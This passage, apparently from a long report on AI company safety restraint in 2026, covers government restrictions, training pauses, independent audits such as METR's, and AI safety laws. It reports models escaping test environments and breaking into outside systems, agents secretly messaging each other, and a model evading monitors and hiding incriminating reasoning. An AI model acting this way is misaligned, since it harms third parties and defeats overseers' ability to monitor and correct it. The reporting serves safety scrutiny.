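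The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. In a letter described by Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
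- report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic separately promised to let officials test models before release if those models advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also interrupted harmless programming work more often. By Anthropic's account, government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so the suspension may have improved safety only slightly.

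Lutnick wrote in his letter that the department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. That is a serious penalty, which the White House accord lacks. But a penalty works best when a company knows how to avoid it, and the government had published no criteria. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, made a similar point in Roytburg and Nolan's article, describing an informal licensing system "with no consistent rules".

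*Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5* argues that the order slowed the most safety-focused company while its rivals carried on. OpenAI soon faced milder restrictions. In late June, the White House asked it to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

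OpenAI agreed, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It began the limited release on 26 June and opened the model to everyone on 9 July, after the government approved. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks but didn't say what they were, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). OpenAI therefore lost about two weeks of general sales, but outsiders can't tell how much safer the delay made the model.

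### OpenAI pauses after the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI models left a controlled testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages for months without its employees knowing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that watching agents' records closely is basic practice. OpenAI said it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

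OpenAI could then either repair its systems while training continued or stop work until the repairs were finished. It stopped different activities for different periods. In August, it added restrictions after finding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that was not involved in the breach. The table combines the company's August and September announcements.

| What OpenAI paused | For how long | What allowed work to resume |
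|---|---|---|
| Research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access | Some work resumed fairly quickly; other work took longer | A more secure way to run code, then a review of each type of work |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, including some Astra training | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and stricter alignment standards |
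| Internal Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | From 7 August; a significant amount was still on hold on 18 August | Moving the work to systems that met the rules |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for the training environment |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | OpenAI did not specify |

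This was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns, according to Forlini. Customers could still use its existing models, and work on products for them continued. The company said the changes had delayed its research at great cost, but it gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the breach alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

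OpenAI spent part of the pause adding precautions that it could have taken earlier. It now requires automatic monitoring of all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and said its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The public got a version with strong limits on hacking, while a small group of testers got access for advanced security work. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, and said this took a lot of computing power.

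The company's tests suggest the delay produced a safer model. When testers tried to get around the rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based partly on the Hugging Face incident, Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

However, these were OpenAI's own tests, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, because Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told Astra to evade their monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI therefore released a better-behaved model whose misbehavior would be harder to detect. OpenAI also decided for itself which improvements were enough to end each pause.

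### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the tests connected to the internet. Two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them.

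Anthropic had largely missed this danger in its spring security drive because it had concentrated on its own systems, not on tests run by outsiders. It now stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its internal ones too. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this work resumed once the company had built a system that could block a model's escape attempt and alert a person, though some training environments were still waiting for checks at the end of August.

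In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in test records that its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued their tasks. It agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

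Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August. A model it was developing had broken into another organisation's system during a test, after an outside testing company made a mistake (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Coverage of the summer's incidents describes no comparable pause at Meta, Google or xAI. These companies may have delayed work without announcing it, or had less reason to delay, since much of the worst behaviour that came to light involved models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

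### Why cyberattacks may encourage restraint

A successful break-in is easier to recognise than many other dangers. Anthropic had struggled for months to decide what its tests of biological knowledge meant, but Astra produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. Investigators can also often trace a real breach to the company whose model was responsible. This made denial harder for OpenAI, though it doesn't fully explain why Anthropic searched for incidents that some victims had missed. Anthropic may have acted out of conscience, or because it realised that the incidents would look much worse if somebody else found them first.

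The potential victims also included powerful companies. Mythos found flaws in the world's main operating systems and browsers, and some of their makers are Anthropic's business partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. If Anthropic had made Mythos available to hackers before those companies could protect themselves, they could have taken business away from it. Less of the harm would therefore have been a safety externality than if the only victims had been, say, hospital patients whose records were stolen.

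Government attention made it even riskier for developers to be caught ignoring a warning. By August, OpenAI had seen officials take a rival's best model off the market in one evening. Members of Congress were already promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill when OpenAI slowed work on Astra, and the company told the administration before announcing the decision. OpenAI might have slowed the work even without this pressure.

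Finally, both companies could hold back a dangerous ability without giving up all their income. Anthropic sold its older models to everyone and Mythos to selected organisations. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 while it worked on Astra. When Astra came out, most customers could use it for ordinary work but couldn't use its most dangerous skills. A pause would be much more expensive if the danger came from an ability every customer wanted, such as working for long periods without supervision.

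### Does competition prevent restraint?

These decisions contradict the strongest version of the claim, that no company can slow down while its rivals continue. Anthropic restricted Mythos and OpenAI stopped training, each without a promise that the other would also slow down. The government ordered the Fable suspension and requested the limited release of GPT-5.6, so those two decisions are weaker evidence.

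But the economic models of racing don't rule out short pauses. In Gan's model, a developer in a race will accept a month's delay if it cuts the accumulated danger by about 8 percent. OpenAI's managers could easily have thought that repairing a system with a known security problem would reduce the danger by that much. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that a leading firm gains by slowing down when racing is dangerous enough to its own profits. The evidence is therefore compatible with the weaker claim that competition keeps restraint short and directs it towards dangers that would hurt the company itself.

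Both companies seem to think competition still limits what they can do alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was important to start building tools to coordinate slowdowns across companies and countries. Anthropic said it was already putting safety first within the company, but that slowing the whole field would require coordination between governments and industry. These statements also suit companies that want their rivals to slow down, so the companies' actions matter more than their statements, and neither company stopped all frontier training.

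The restraint in these cases is also hard to explain by the character of chief executives. Altman mocked Anthropic for restricting Mythos, but within days OpenAI restricted a similar product, and it later paused some of its training. Two leaders who disagreed in public made fairly similar choices when they had similar models, which supports the structural explanation. But OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, or its safety staff may have persuaded Altman.

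So few cases can't settle the question, partly because they weren't independent. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a breach, and both companies were dealing with the same administration. We also mainly know about pauses that companies chose to announce. If a company noticed a danger and carried on, or cancelled a pause because a rival was about to release a better model, outsiders might never hear about it.

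A long pause would be better evidence, especially if no accident or official had forced it and a rival released a stronger model in the meantime. Anthropic's pause in the general release of new advanced models could become such a case, but it began in November and was only a few weeks old by early December.

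## Independent checks on whether AI companies keep their rules

Most of what the public knows about these pauses and releases comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders checking on them have asked both whether a company kept its promise and whether the promise was any good. A company can do well on one question and badly on the other, so a single "safety score" can mislead.

### Promises to the White House

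In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all sixteen companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

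OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average for all sixteen companies was 53 percent. The table shows this average and the results for five of the companies.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Apple | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
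| Marking AI-made audio and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| Reporting what models can and can't do | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 14% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 50% | 55% |
| Sharing safety information | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 0% | 35% |
| Using AI on society's biggest problems | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 0% | 35% |
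| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 34% |
| Protecting models from theft | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two averages because the researchers scored Palantir at 0 in one place and 100 in another. The high average for marking AI-made content is also slightly inflated, because half the companies made no audio or image models and so were very unlikely to fail. The other half still averaged 84 percent.

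Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped their business. All sixteen described what their models could do, which any company would want to tell its customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public safety information with the government.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company might have kept the others without saying so. It might also have had a good reason for silence, since details of its security could help a thief. A company could also earn a point easily. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

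The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better, which would mean that some companies kept their promises without changing what they did.

### How demanding the frameworks are

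In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from older industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

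Anthropic scored 80 percent for keeping its promises to the White House and 34 percent for the quality of its own rules. The two scores concern different documents, but they show how much a company's result depends on what the assessor chooses to measure.

Some of the missing parts would be hard for any AI company to write. Nobody has a proven way to contain a model that escapes human control, and most frameworks described research on this problem instead of listing safeguards, as an older industry would. All twelve frameworks also scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk the company would accept, and most used words such as "severe" without defining them.

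Other gaps are harder to excuse, because banks and airlines worked out long ago how to run internal audits and put a senior executive in charge of risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most scored zero on having such an executive. The companies could do much better without waiting for new science. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, and 75 percent on governance alone.

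These grades have limits too. They cover what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. They mostly reflect whether a company made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who also worked on this study, so a company loses marks for disagreeing with SaferAI about what good risk management looks like. Anthropic's score of 34 percent predates the company's February 2026 rewrite of its document.

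### A report card from a campaign group

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade AI companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded each company in up to six areas, and the Institute averaged the grades.

No company in the index scored above C+, which was also the top grade in the previous edition. Anthropic kept its C+, Google DeepMind kept its C, and Meta rose from D to D+. xAI fell from D to F, the same grade as DeepSeek and Mistral. The index lists OpenAI's grade as both C and C+, so it is unclear whether OpenAI slipped or kept its C+. Its score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the value of a C+.

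The experts could weigh the indicators however they liked, and the Institute keeps their individual grades secret, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. The experts also had to take the companies' statements as true. Four of the nine companies didn't return the Institute's survey, which left less evidence in those four companies' favour.

The Institute isn't neutral either, because it campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The Institute chose the indicators and the experts, some of whom are also campaigners. A more lenient panel would probably have given higher grades but still ranked Anthropic above xAI, so the ranking seems more reliable than the grades.

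The index's finding that four leading companies had weakened or abandoned their pause pledges depends less on opinion, because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks. The experts' view of the consequences is more debatable. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The same companies have become more willing to talk about pausing development together. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But according to the Institute, all of them wanted well-funded developers in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None offered to pause first, and they left open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

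### Three disputed releases

General scores are little help in determining whether a company broke a particular rule. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes three releases that the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, considers violations.

In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a computer than when it chats. Even if xAI is right, a company that wants an exception for coding models can write it into the rule before releasing them.

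Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that the old evaluations still applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later said that it had done further evaluations and that they confirmed the release was safe.

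A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which is plausible but unproven. If Google did carry out the extra evaluations, its main failing was not publishing them when people could have used them.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that, under OpenAI's safety framework, this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. But it called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.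 Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and found the wording unambiguous.

We have all three replies from the companies' accuser, who may not have presented them in their strongest form. Still, no outside body had the power to settle any of the disputes before the model went on sale. xAI was the easiest company to catch because it had set a number. It would have been much safer from criticism if it had promised only that its models would be "reasonably honest".

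### METR inside Anthropic

People who rely on published documents can't check a company's unreleased models. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, see much more than its published documents.

METR had already reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports, not always favourably. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated AI research. One problem was that Anthropic had cited a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions.

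METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no money from Anthropic but had free use of the company's models.

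In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covered well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can mark the answer. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

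The factor of two mattered because Anthropic used it in its threshold for automated research. In August, the company had publicly said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the best estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

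Anthropic's public statement was defensible, especially as the company considered its estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But the statement gave readers no indication of how close the company was to its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic meant as an early warning.

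METR published both documents on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The assessment may have hurried that announcement, but it wasn't the only cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic had already told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

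Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers about the removals. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

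The explanation is plausible, though it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets. Publishing detailed methods for faster AI research would speed up the race. Rivals can still learn from the assessment roughly how fast Anthropic is moving, and Fudenberg and Koh thought that kind of information could help firms hold back. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the removals as necessary to get any assessment at all. He also wants Congress to subpoena the full version, which would let public officials see the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

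METR's independence has limits as well. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny adds that a member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR itself warned that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the removals.

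METR depends on AI companies for access, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on factories for their fees, and this could tempt it to be lenient too, though it has now criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports. The terms have also improved since a separate review in October. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was written under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication altogether, though Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything.

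In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review, Anthropic says it now wants evaluators to have access like that of employees and to own no shares in the company. OpenAI has also let METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and they found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR hasn't verified this.

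### What the law requires

None of these evaluators can punish a company. Governments can, and since 2025 several have made safety frameworks a legal duty.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Manage severe risks; a company can show this by signing the code and giving regulators a framework that meets its criteria |
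| When it applies | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum penalties in California and the EU differ enormously. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would earn enough in less than half an hour to pay California's maximum fine for one violation. The EU's maximum would be about $600 million. In both places, the expected penalty is smaller than the maximum because a regulator has to discover and prove the violation. A public finding that a company had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine, particularly if it was trying to sell shares.

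There has been little time for enforcement. New York's law isn't in force yet, and the EU gained its power to fine AI developers only in August. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 before SB 53 applied. The Google and OpenAI releases came afterwards, but Gallagher mentions no penalty for either. California would also face a difficult argument in court because, as Stelling and colleagues note, nobody yet knows what counts as violating a framework.

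California's SB 53 also leaves more to the company than the EU's code does. The code lists what a framework must contain, while SB 53 lists topics that a framework must cover but mostly lets the company decide how strict to be. It also lets a company weaken its framework later, as long as the company publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days.

### Why companies write two rulebooks

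Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no required safeguards for each. OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties. Both companies therefore keep their most detailed promises outside the documents they wrote for the law.

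If a company can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, its lawyers will want the framework's promises to be vague. Suppose one company promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for six weeks, while another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". A rival then launches a strong product, and both companies cut their testing to two weeks. Both did the same thing, but only the first broke its framework and risks a fine.

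Larger fines would make the problem worse. If the penalty rose from $1 million to $1 billion, the first company would have more reason to keep its promise, but also more reason not to make it in the first place. Requiring companies to follow their own rules works properly only when someone else sets minimum requirements for those rules.

A more charitable explanation for having two documents is that a company can experiment in a voluntary policy. Anthropic probably wouldn't have set a security goal it wasn't sure of meeting on time if missing the deadline were illegal. If the law covered everything a company wrote about safety, the company might write less. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it still partly covers the voluntary documents.

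Both explanations could be true of the same company. A useful test would be whether the company moves promises from its voluntary policy into its legal one once it has shown it can keep them. Anthropic now says it can run its protections against biological weapons at reasonable cost whatever its rivals do, so it could start with those.

### Who should write the standard

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, defends the flexibility of SB 53. According to Gallagher's summary, he argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to know the best standards, so people who understand the technology should lead. Anthropic's experience gives his argument some support. Its specialists wrote detailed thresholds in 2023 and found within three years that they couldn't tell whether a model had crossed some of them. A legislature would probably have done worse and had more trouble correcting its mistakes.

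But Ball's argument is stronger on methods than on how much safety to demand. Legislators may not know the best way to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, but they can still require a company to run a serious test, let an outsider check the result, and withhold the model if it fails.

Gallagher prefers an arrangement like the one for company accounts in the United States, where an expert non-profit writes the standards and a federal agency oversees the non-profit. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that the government decide what results it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways of achieving those results. Competition might produce better methods, but New York's emissions-testing garages also competed under state licences, and some attracted customers by passing dirty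 cars. The government would therefore have to check the private regulators' work as well as license them.

Federal law could settle some of this, but American politicians disagree about what it should do. In March 2026, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without creating a federal requirement that companies have safety frameworks. Three major proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government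 evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause to other people.
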